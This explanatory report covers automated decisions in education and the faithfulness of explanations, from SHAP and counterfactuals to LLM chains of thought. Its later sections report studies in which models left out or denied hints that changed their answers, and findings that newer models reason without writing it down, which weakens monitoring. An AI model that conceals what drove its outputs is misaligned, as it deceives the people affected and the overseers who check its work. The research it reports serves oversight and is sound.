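### France published one algorithm and kept the others secret

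Since 2018, French students have applied to university through a national platform called Parcoursup. The previous system sometimes drew lots between equally good applicants to oversubscribed courses such as law and psychology. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, objected that this had no legal basis. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Parcoursup works and how universities explain their refusals.

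Selection on Parcoursup has two stages. First, each course ranks its applicants. Some departments do this by hand, and others use what the French call local algorithms, often a spreadsheet that weights school marks and other details. A national algorithm then uses these rankings to match students to places. The government published the national algorithm's code in 2018, but the law that created Parcoursup let universities keep secret the local algorithms that ranked applicants, to protect the confidentiality of academic deliberations.

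A students' union, UNEF, asked the University of the Antilles for its local algorithm. A court in Guadeloupe ordered the university to hand it over in February 2019, but the Conseil d'État overturned the order that June. It held that only an applicant could ask, and only about the criteria and reasons that applied to her own case. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld the law on the condition that, after each admissions round, every institution publish the criteria it used and say how far it relied on an algorithm, though not the algorithm itself.

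This arrangement gives individuals more information than outsiders. That matters because local criteria can include factors applicants would not expect. France's Court of Auditors reported in 2020 that some selective courses took into account which school an applicant had attended. An applicant who asks about her own refusal might learn that her school was considered, but she could not find out how much this affected applicants from schools like hers.

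The individual right is also hard to use in practice. Tajouri and colleagues report around 23,000 appeals a year to the regional education authorities, and a single department may receive another 500 to 1,000 requests directly. Academics lack the time and training to answer so many, so they often send standard replies, sometimes generated by software. One head of a psychology department admitted that selecting by marks, without considering motivation, was "more practical and more protective for teaching teams". In a 2019 survey, 27% of students considered the platform unfair.

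Most local algorithms are probably simple enough to explain in a paragraph. The obstacles are confidentiality and workload.

### How Texas scores essays by machine

Texas has used an automated engine since December 2023 to score written answers in STAAR, its state school tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the method. The engine measures features of writing quality, such as grammar, spelling and sentence variety, and features related to meaning. Essays receive up to 6 points for ideas and up to 4 for conventions such as spelling. For each part of the score, the developers train one model to predict the first human scorer's mark and another to predict the second's. The software combines the two predictions and reports the most likely total.

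An automated engine scores each answer, and another model estimates how likely a human is to agree with that score. Human scorers rescore the least certain answers, some unusual ones, and a random 10% as a check, and their scores replace the engine's. In spring 2024, the engine alone scored about 72% of 9.7 million answers.

The agency accepts the engine's scoring of a short-answer question if the engine matches the final human score no more than 5.25 percentage points less often than two humans match each other. Every question passed its tests that spring. The agency publishes the kinds of features the engine uses and detailed statistics on agreement. These help an oversight body, but a child cannot learn from them why her essay received 4 points instead of 6.

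The software gives a zero, without using these models, to essays of eight words or fewer and to essays that are at least 80% copied from the passage or the question. In 2024, these two rules alone gave zeros to about 15% of third-grade essays, affecting more than 50,000 children aged eight or nine. Most of those essays may well have deserved a zero. But no person checks the zeros given by these rules, which are the simplest in the system, while a person does review scores that the complex model is uncertain about.

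### What the rescoring figures can tell

Families and school districts in Texas can ask for a human to rescore an answer. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 2,758 such requests for written reading answers in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. About one in five of the 2026 requests, more than 13,300, led to a higher score.

Computers had given only 58% of the scores that went up, so the 20% figure is not the machine's error rate. Humans had given the other 42%, although they score only about a quarter of the answers. That does not make the machine the better marker, because the hardest answers go to humans and districts choose which answers to send for rescoring. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), in the fuller text in San Angelo LIVE!, reports that fewer than 0.5% of all written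 reading answers changed. The state prefers this figure, but it counts every answer nobody rechecked as correct. A fair estimate would need humans to rescore a random sample of the computer's scores and another of scores given by other humans.

Even then, somebody would have to decide whose score is right. A group of districts sued over the scoring, and a Texas appeals court ruled for the state in July 2025. Its chief justice wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". Essays do pose this difficulty, but it also counts against the state, because the agency relies on agreement with humans to show that the engine works.

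The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025 and that 85% came back with higher scores. Nearly 40% rose by four points or more on the ten-point scale. Nobody has publicly explained these increases, which are hard to dismiss as ordinary disagreement.

At one Dallas high school, rescoring raised the scores on 22 of 59 tests and moved seven students from a fail to a pass, which spared some of them a remedial class. Rescoring costs $50 if the score stays the same, and the principal doubted that many of his students' parents, most of whom have low incomes, would take that risk. The district paid instead, so whether a student's test was rescored depended partly on her superintendent. The state says scoring everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year,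 which is at most about $6 for each of the 3.2 million students who took the reading tests in 2026.

A larger correction in 2026 involved questions that ask for a single word or number. Software checks these answers against fixed rules instead of using the engine. The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students gained credit when experts reviewed the answers in the summer, twice as many as gained it from the rescoring requests. The agency gave the example of a child who typed "ferst" for "first". Five districts and nine schools received better official ratings because of the review. Anyone could have understood the original rules, but they were wrong for thousands of children, and the mistake was found only because people reread the answers.

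### An essay worth six that scored zero

According to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2024), the state trains its scoring software on thousands of essays that humans have already scored, tests it on others, and sends a person any essay the software cannot handle. Humans also score 10% of the essays a second time.

In July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell compared her students' essays with their preliminary scores and thought three scores looked wrong. An assistant superintendent reread the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The state's contractor, Cognia, investigated and found about 1,400 wrong scores among 750,000 essays, spread over 145 districts, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), an article on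 Boston.com. Cognia rescored them before families received the final results.

That is fewer than two essays in a thousand, a low rate by the standards of human marking. If the 10% check was a random sample, human scorers should have reread about 140 of the 1,400 essays, but the teacher's complaint, rather than this check, set off the investigation. She needed no explanation of the model because she had the essay, the score and enough experience to see that they did not match, and the state had given schools a period in which to object. The department publicly blamed a "temporary technical issue", which is too vague to help another state avoid the same fault.

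### AI readers for application essays

Some American universities now use similar tools on application essays. Virginia Tech announced in July 2025 that an AI model would replace one of the two people who had scored each short essay. The model and the remaining reader score every essay out of 12, and if their scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads it. The university, which had received more than 57,000 applications the year before, expected to save at least 8,000 hours and send decisions about a month earlier.

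Virginia Tech told applicants in advance, and its design is more cautious than Texas's because a human reads every essay. The two-point rule catches an unusual mistake by either the human or the model, but not an error that both make. The university trained the model on earlier applicants' essays and its own scoring guide, so if its past readers undervalued some kinds of writing, the human and the model could give such an essay similar scores that are both too low, and nobody would review it.

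In January 2025, the student newspaper at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill reported that the admissions office was using AI to assess the grammar and style of applicants' essays. Applicants and parents complained, and the university answered that trained staff still evaluated every application in full. Its practice may have been no riskier than Virginia Tech's, but many people first learned of it from a newspaper.

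### What England's regulator allows

Ofqual took a stricter line than Texas or Massachusetts. It told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the only marker of a student's work breaks its rules. In its policy paper on AI in qualifications, Ofqual (2024) reasons that marking decisions require human judgement, and that the potential for bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marks unfair. Better technology could eventually address the second concern but not the first, because the rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" (quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*). Exam boards may still use AI to support human markers and check their work.

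The same policy paper does not count software as AI if human experts set its marking rules and it cannot depart from them. A Texas-style engine that learned from scored essays could almost certainly not mark alone in England, but a program that applies a fixed rule to reject the misspelling "ferst" probably could. The paper also distinguishes AI from statistical modelling. The 2020 grading formula was statistical modelling, so the ban on sole AI marking would not have prevented Ofqual's worst failure.

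Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told members of Parliament in January 2026 that students who take important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He also warned that the present appeals system, in which a student can request a second human review, would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the main marker.

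That month Ofqual repeated the ban on AI as a sole marker in a working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking*, which it published to encourage discussion of how exam boards might use AI. In July 2026 Ofqual replaced the 2024 policy paper with a new version, prepared at the request of three government ministers, including, for the first time, the one responsible for business and trade. In its summary, Ofqual puts more emphasis on "safe AI driven innovation and growth" and promises proportionate and transparent rules, but neither repeats nor withdraws the ban.

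## Are explanations of black-box models accurate?

Most of the programs in these cases did sums that people could have followed if the institution had shown them. A university that scores applicants with a large decision forest has no short sum to show Ana, so it would have to fill her letter with a post-hoc explanation. The letter is then only as good as the explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what the model really did. Researchers have tested this mostly on models that score structured data, such as marks and application fields. (Explanations that language models write raise problems of their own.)

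### Different reasons for the same decision

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

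The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk labels from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on simpler models. When the researchers showed practitioners and academics pairs of explanations and asked which to rely on, in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

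Some of this disagreement is harmless. Ana's LIME slopes were all positive because an increase in any feature helps, while her SHAP values were all negative because she is below average on every feature. By one measure Krishna and colleagues use, the share of top features with the same sign, these explanations disagree completely, yet anyone who knows the formula can see why both are correct. With a black box, people cannot easily tell whether two explanations conflict because they measure different things or because one is wrong.

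SHAP can also explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next. To estimate what a model would predict without knowing a feature, the software substitutes values from a sample of other people, and each run may draw a different sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same model and the same person with samples of 100, a size common in the official tutorials. In one example, the first run's top three reasons for refusing a loan were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan, while the second run's were savings, the checking account and credit history.

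How often the leading reason changes between runs depends on the data and the model. With one type of neural network, the leading reason differed in 43% of pairs of runs on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. On two much smaller datasets, the usual leading reason stayed first in about 96% of runs. The features' shares changed little, but when several are nearly equal, a small change is enough to reorder them. The order could change even when the model was confident. This matters most to a lender that has to state its principal reasons, because the order determines which reasons the applicant reads.

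Repeating the calculation can expose much of this instability. One set of 9,000 explanations took the team about 24 hours on a single processor, or roughly ten seconds each, so a university could repeat the calculation several times for each applicant and report only the reasons that keep coming up. A shortcut is to replace the random sample with a fixed summary of typical people. Repeated runs then mostly produce the same reasons, but for the 45,000 borrowers, 78% to 90% of the top-three lists differed markedly from those calculated with the full data.

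Attributions also depend on how the data is prepared. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a decision forest on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. He then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, a routine simplification. Depending on the bands, the prediction changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people he tested. For 45% to 94% of them, the prediction stayed the same but SHAP's figure for age changed by more than it normally would between reruns. Part of that change is legitimate, since the model received different ages. The order of the features barely changed, so a letter that ranked Ana's reasons would have been less affected than one that gave points for each.

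### Explanations that hide a bias

The cases so far involved honest developers, but explanations can also be manipulated. According to Patel's summary, Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can hide a biased model behind innocent-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. This is not evidence that any company does so, but it makes explanations less useful as a defence. A supplier accused of discrimination cannot clear itself with SHAP charts that show no contribution from sex or ethnicity. An oversight body has to compare the decisions themselves, as Collier did at St George's.

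An explanation can mislead even if nobody rigs the model, because there are usually several true explanations to choose from. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model rejects. It would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The employer can tell him about the experience and not mention race. A fuller check for discrimination has to test combinations of characteristics, since a model might reject a woman of colour if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

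An office can skew feature attributions in a similar way. If it wants to play down the role of prior credit, it can compare Ana only with other applicants who lack it.

### What an explanation can rule out

Honesty and unlimited computing power would still leave a limit in principle. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what people learn from a local explanation that they could not learn from the decision alone. Call F the set of all models that the university might be using, as far as Ana knows. The score and the explanation each narrow it down:

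F_predict = the models in F that give Ana the same score

F_explain = the models in F_predict that also produce the same explanation for her

Now draw a random sample S of other applicants and list every pattern of scores that the models could give them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

Pr(F_explain allows fewer patterns on S than F_predict) > 0

There must be some chance that the explanation rules out at least one way the model might treat other people. This matters to Ana because she could be one of those other applicants next year, with a better exam mark. Advice about what to change is a claim about how the model would treat a record different from her present one.

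If she knows that the model is a weighted sum, its three slopes pass this test. She can use them and her score of 5.5 to work out the whole formula, and then calculate that Ben scores 5.6.

Suppose instead that she knows only that the model is a decision tree, which may be of any size, and the university tells her that an exam mark of 88 would have got her a place. The explanation is then uninformative, for the following reason:

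1. Pick any 1,000 other applicants and any pattern of offers and refusals among them, however bizarre.
2. A tree with enough questions can lead each of these applicants to a separate endpoint, so some tree produces exactly that pattern.
3. Add two endpoints to it: a refusal for Ana's real record, and an offer for the same record with 88 marks.
4. The enlarged tree fits everything the university told Ana, and it still treats the other 1,000 applicants in the bizarre way.

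This works for every pattern, so the explanation rules out none of them. The model might refuse people with 89 marks, and Ana could not prove otherwise.

SHAP has the same weakness. Ana's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for records that share at least one value with hers. A big enough tree can put any sample of other applicants into endpoints so small that they contain none of those records, which leaves her SHAP values unchanged. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for explanations based on the model's slope at one point. No finite number of further explanations helps.

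Explanations become informative once the recipient knows that the model is simple enough. A tree that asks at most K questions has at most 2ᴷ endpoints, which limits how irregular its decisions can be. Slopes become informative if they cannot change abruptly. A counterfactual is informative even for a tree of unlimited size if it is certain to be the nearest one, because everyone closer to the refused applicant must then be refused too. The usual search software does not guarantee this. An anchor is an if-then rule that covers the applicant and nearly always leads to the same result. For trees of unlimited size, it is informative only if it always leads to that result.

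One objection is that real models learn from data and are less contrived than the trees in the proof. Günther and colleagues consider only what a recipient can rule out with certainty, and leave probabilistic arguments to future work. Their proofs also assume that features vary continuously, so that no other applicant matches the altered record exactly. But Ana's marks are whole numbers, which allow only 1,414 different records. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative in a case close to hers, where the model is constant on each cell of a fixed grid.

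But the objection has limits. The paper plots a decision forest whose result flips back almost as soon as the input moves away from the counterfactual. Being informative is also a very low standard. A tree with up to 20 successive questions can have more than a million endpoints, so the proof shows that the explanation excludes something only when the sample contains about a million other applicants.

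### What a loan applicant reads into a counterfactual

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she increase the balance to $14,000. She works out that if she earns $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

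Her plan rests on assumptions that the bank's message does not support. She assumes monotonicity, meaning that if $14,000 is enough then $15,000 is too, and that a higher income cannot hurt. She also assumes that the counterfactual is stable, so it still works if other details, such as her age, change a little. She may even assume stability around the input, meaning that the same change would work for people much like her. The counterfactual guarantees only that the model would approve a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has exactly $14,000, and she will no longer match that description by the time she has saved the money.

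A doctor could misread SHAP in a similar way. In one group of patients, the SHAP values for age rise with age, so the doctor might expect a patient's predicted risk of heart disease to rise as they get older. But for one patient in the group, the predicted risk falls as age increases, because changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other features.

Günther and colleagues inferred these misreadings from how people use explanations and did not measure how common they are. The misreadings would do no harm under Ana's formula, because all its weights are positive and any exam mark of 88 or higher would get her in unless her essay score fell. If a forest model made the decision, somebody would have to check whether that was still true.

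### Stating where an explanation holds

One proposed remedy is an explanation card, a short text that gives an explanation and its limits. An example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. This works as long as she keeps more than 100 marks in savings and does not open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might. Applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same refusal and advice.

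A card like this would have warned the 32-year-old, and Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with a stated region of stability is informative. But the card cannot make that region larger. If the advice survives only tiny changes, the card shows that the advice is nearly useless. The card also does not prevent deception, because the provider calculates both the explanation and its limits, so an auditor would still have to check them.

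Regions are easy to read off a small tree. For SHAP, the card shows how much the prediction changed when the researchers varied one feature for 50 similar patients, and another patient might fall outside that range. The researchers have not yet tested whether applicants or doctors understand the cards. The German card also shows that opening a checking account could put a loan at risk, but it cannot show why that is justified.

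A more modest repair is a robust counterfactual, a change that would still succeed if other details shifted slightly. Under Ana's formula, 88 marks bring her to exactly 6.0, while 90 bring her to 6.1 and leave room for a slip of two marks, but she has to achieve more. Some researchers offer a range of values instead of a single one, and Günther and colleagues cite evidence that people find ranges easier to understand. Both approaches cover only the shifts their designers allowed for, which may not include two years of ageing, and neither shows whether the refusal was right.

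### A ranking of methods for the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability. They then judged which properties each article of the act requires and combined the ratings into scores between 0 and 1. For Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, they treated robustness, faithfulness and low complexity as equally important, and SHAP came first. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to build a set of if-then rules, came third.

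The table shows scores calculated from the published ratings for four of the methods. The last row shows what SHAP would score with the lowest possible stability rating.

| Method | Robustness | Faithfulness | Low complexity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
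| SHAP, if rated 1 for stability | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The ratings are expert judgments. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers reviewed the literature and changed every one. They gave SHAP 4 out of 5 for stability and two counterfactual-type methods only 1, because those methods' results vary between runs. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP's results also vary between runs, at least when the software estimates them from small samples. With a stability rating of 1, SHAP would fall just behind Anchors, but with a 2 it would still come first, at 0.71. Sovrano and colleagues checked that changing the legal weights does not change the order, but did not report a similar check for the ratings. SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness also applies only to exact values.

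The ranking is still useful for buying software. It turns vague legal wording into properties a university can ask a supplier about, and it excludes unsuitable methods, such as partial dependence plots for explaining an individual decision. But a method's general rating does not show that its explanation of a particular model is faithful, and the researchers warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

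### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Ana might accept an imperfect explanation if it helped her overturn the refusal. Freiesleben, Meding and König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that popular explanation methods cannot give her sufficient grounds to do so. They judge a decision by the decision maker's own standard. For example, a bank that lends to anyone with more than a 90% chance of repaying makes a mistake if it refuses someone whose details actually warrant an estimate of 95%.

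A counterfactual might show that the bank's model would approve someone almost identical to a refused applicant. This doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong. Even if similar people should get the same result, the mistake could be the approval. Different results for similar people also may not be mistakes, because every threshold separates some people who are almost identical. Ana's formula refuses her with 87 marks and admits her with 88, and both results are correct.

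LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose it shows that a higher income lowers the predicted chance of repayment, and the applicant is right that income should never do that. Then the model's estimates are wrong for some inputs close to hers, perhaps by too little to affect any decision. Most models are wrong for some inputs, so this is poor evidence about her own case.

Freiesleben and colleagues consider three grounds strong enough to reverse a decision. The record may contain a wrong detail. The person may have evidence that the model did not use, such as early drafts that support a student accused of cheating. Or there may be predictive multiplicity, meaning that equally good models make different predictions about the person.

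The last of these does not meet their own standard. Suppose the university trains 100 equally good models, of which 70 refuse Ana and 30 admit her. Whichever answer is right, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong. That is a strong reason for a human to review her case, but it does not show that the refusal was wrong, since most of the models would refuse her.

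Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision. Explanations are more likely to meet the first standard, which is lower. A strange counterfactual may justify a review even if it can't settle whether the decision was wrong. Where the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, it also entitles them to human intervention.

Some counterfactuals are almost enough on their own to show that a decision was wrong. If changing only Kenji's race would have got him the job, he does not have to prove that the model misjudged his ability, because race should not have counted at all. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside such ethical grounds, so their argument covers prediction errors but not discrimination. The reasoning in Kenji's case also applies to anything an institution has promised to ignore. If Ana's university had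 said that prior credit would not count, a counterfactual in which changing only her credit got her admitted would be evidence that the university broke its promise. Such evidence is especially relevant to admissions, where people may disagree about what a correct decision is even after they know how the students did.

An explanation can also show people what evidence to bring. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. When he learns from a counterfactual explanation that his diet made the difference, he can reply that a vegan diet usually raises the risk through a lack of iron, which doesn't apply to him because he has a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. His diagnosis undermines the prediction, but he learned that it was relevant from the explanation. To make this argument, he also needed more medical knowledge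 than most patients have.

Explanations are a poor substitute for the recorded data when someone is looking for errors in it, because a counterfactual explanation reveals an error only if it happens to involve the incorrect detail.

Several of these researchers want people to be able to test the model directly. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) distinguishes "Why this decision?" from "Was it correct?" and proposes a right to test decisions with changed inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access, and Huang and Grote would add a case worker to help people choose their questions. These tests show the model's own output, so no separate explanation method can distort the result. Kenji could use one to ask about race even if his employer didn't want him to.

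Each answer still covers only one record, and the university would have to limit the number of questions. *Beyond Explanation* presents this right as a way to produce evidence without disclosing a model's internals, but whether the internals stay hidden depends on the model and on what the answers contain. If the university returned scores, an applicant could recover Ana's formula just as an outside auditor could.

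## Can a language model explain its own grade or recommendation?

Suppose the university replaces the person who marks Ana's essay with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and asks it for a mark out of 6 with reasons. It returns a 4 and a short rationale: the argument is clear, but Ana gives only one example and does not answer the obvious objection. This rationale is much easier to read than a list of SHAP values. But even if it is a fair comment on the essay, it may not describe how the model arrived at the 4.

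An LLM is a neural network that writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of one, from all the text so far. The 4 is one such token. The calculation behind it may have depended on Ana's argument, her spelling, or a note about her school elsewhere in the file. The rationale is more tokens that fit the text before them. Developers train models to give correct and convincing replies, and neither aim requires the stated reasons to match the calculation.

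### Reasons before the mark and reasons after it

If a university asks a language model for reasons after the model has written a mark, those reasons cannot have influenced the mark. The university can test how reliable such reasons are by changing the mark, say from 4 to 2, before asking for them. If the model defends the 2 just as fluently, it will probably defend any mark placed in the text.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) compares it to a journal. The model writes down some intermediate thoughts, takes them as input for another pass, and repeats this until it has an answer. These notes can therefore change the grade, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, but users may see only the final reply.

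Even the reasoning a model writes out before answering, called its chain of thought, may have little effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the effect varied substantially from task to task, so an exam office can learn little about essay grading from a good result on arithmetic.

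### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers usually don't know the real reason for an LLM's answer, so they introduce one themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular option. If the answer switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and they can check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

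Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023. They changed models' answers by suggesting an answer or by putting the correct option in a predictable position. The models' written reasoning gave other grounds for the new answers and did not mention these hints.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so looking thorough was no sign that an explanation was complete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote that the question contained no hint, although the hint had changed its answer.

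Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size.

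Only one of the 12 models, DeepSeek-R1, was also in the 2025 study, and the rates depend on who judges whether a passage acknowledges a hint. When Young applied three ways of judging to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. The higher figures are therefore not good evidence that the problem is fading.

The differences between kinds of hint matter more for grading. Models mentioned consistency hints, such as an earlier answer, in only 35.5% of cases, and sycophancy hints, in which somebody suggests an answer, in 53.9%. Markers regularly meet both kinds of influence, for instance when a file contains last year's grade or a teacher's remark that the student is very able.

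Ana would also see less than the researchers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, by a keyword count on the same kind of test, 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Keyword counts are crude, since they may include passages that mention a hint only to dismiss it. Still, the gap is large enough that an office investigating a disputed mark should ask for the chain of thought as well as the reply.

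Training can make a model's explanations less accurate. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for giving answers that a hint revealed, it learned to use the hint but mentioned it less than 2% of the time. A supplier that trains a grader only to match human marks runs a similar risk, because that training doesn't reward the grader for giving accurate reasons.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against reading these rates as a measure of unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any account of a complicated process leaves things out, and the steps it does include may be real. This is a good reason not to treat 25% as the share of honest explanations. But the omission still matters to an affected person if the missing item decided her case. A rationale that accurately described Ana's one example but omitted the influence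 of her school's name would mislead her about what she most needed to know.

The experiments are also limited because they use multiple-choice questions, where a model can switch to the hinted option, which isn't possible with essays. A university could adapt the design by submitting 200 essays twice, adding a line about the student's previous grades to one copy, and comparing the marks. If 40 marks rose and 6 of those 40 rationales mentioned the grades, the acknowledgement rate would be 15%, but the university would already have found the fault from the marks alone, much as Collier did at St George's.

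### Models that need less written reasoning

Researchers have a further reason for doubt in late 2026 because the newest models can do more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people check on AI systems are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

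In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

An experienced teacher takes a few minutes to mark a short essay. The comparison with mathematics is loose because the tasks differ, but it suggests that a recent model may not need written reasoning to mark an essay. If so, the reasoning it prints could be accurate, but the mark would no longer depend on it.

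OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what changes how much people can learn from a model's chain of thought. The researchers measured how well models solve problems without a chain of thought, and how well they can control what a chain of thought contains. Models get better at solving problems without one as they get better at predicting text, and with some changes to their architecture. Their control over its contents can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and with training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for what people can learn from the reasoning, but expects the reasoning to become less informative as models improve. If it does, models that are better at grading may also give less informative reasoning for their grades.

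Written reasoning still has some use. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that people or programs checking a model do better with its chain of thought than with its actions alone, and that longer chains are typically more informative. This does not quite contradict Anthropic's 2025 finding about length, because Anthropic compared reasoning that mentioned a hint with reasoning that did not, while *Monitoring Monitorability* measured how well a monitor could detect certain behaviour. These findings give a grading office a reason to store the full reasoning with each mark.

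### Translating a model's internal activity

If a model's written reasons are incomplete, one alternative is to examine the network itself. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards methods that inspect internal activity directly, partly because the models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Its example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models do.

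At each step, an LLM's internal activity is a long list of numbers, called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate it into prose with two copies of the model:

activations → description in words → reconstructed activations

The first copy writes the description, and the second tries to reconstruct the original activations from the description alone. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as close as possible. A vague description would make this harder, so training favours descriptions that carry information about the activations.

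The most interesting result for grading is that these descriptions reveal traits of a user that the model could infer from the text, such as gender or occupation. A description of the activations might show that the network had registered Ana's sex, which a rationale for her mark would be very unlikely to mention. That would give an auditor something to investigate, but it would not show that her sex affected the mark, because a network can hold information that it does not use.

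The descriptions may also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training directly rewards only good reconstructions, not faithful or even readable descriptions. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models, and they confirmed their case studies with independent methods. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

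A more basic difficulty for a university is that the method requires access to the model's activations, which suppliers of commercial models normally don't share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so a university that runs an open model on its own computers could try the method. Most universities would need outside experts to do much with it.

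### Agreement with human markers

Whether the reasons are faithful would matter less if the marks were beyond dispute. They are not. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, gave three LLMs 761 psychology assignments that staff at three English universities had already marked. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

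κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ ÷ Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here O is the share of assignments with human mark i and machine mark j, and E is the share expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares each gap, a ten-mark disagreement counts a hundred times as much as a one-mark disagreement.

The best result was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. On this measure, GPT-5.4 did best of the three models at Cambridge but worst at Manchester Metropolitan, so a university could not have predicted its own results from a supplier's good figures at another.

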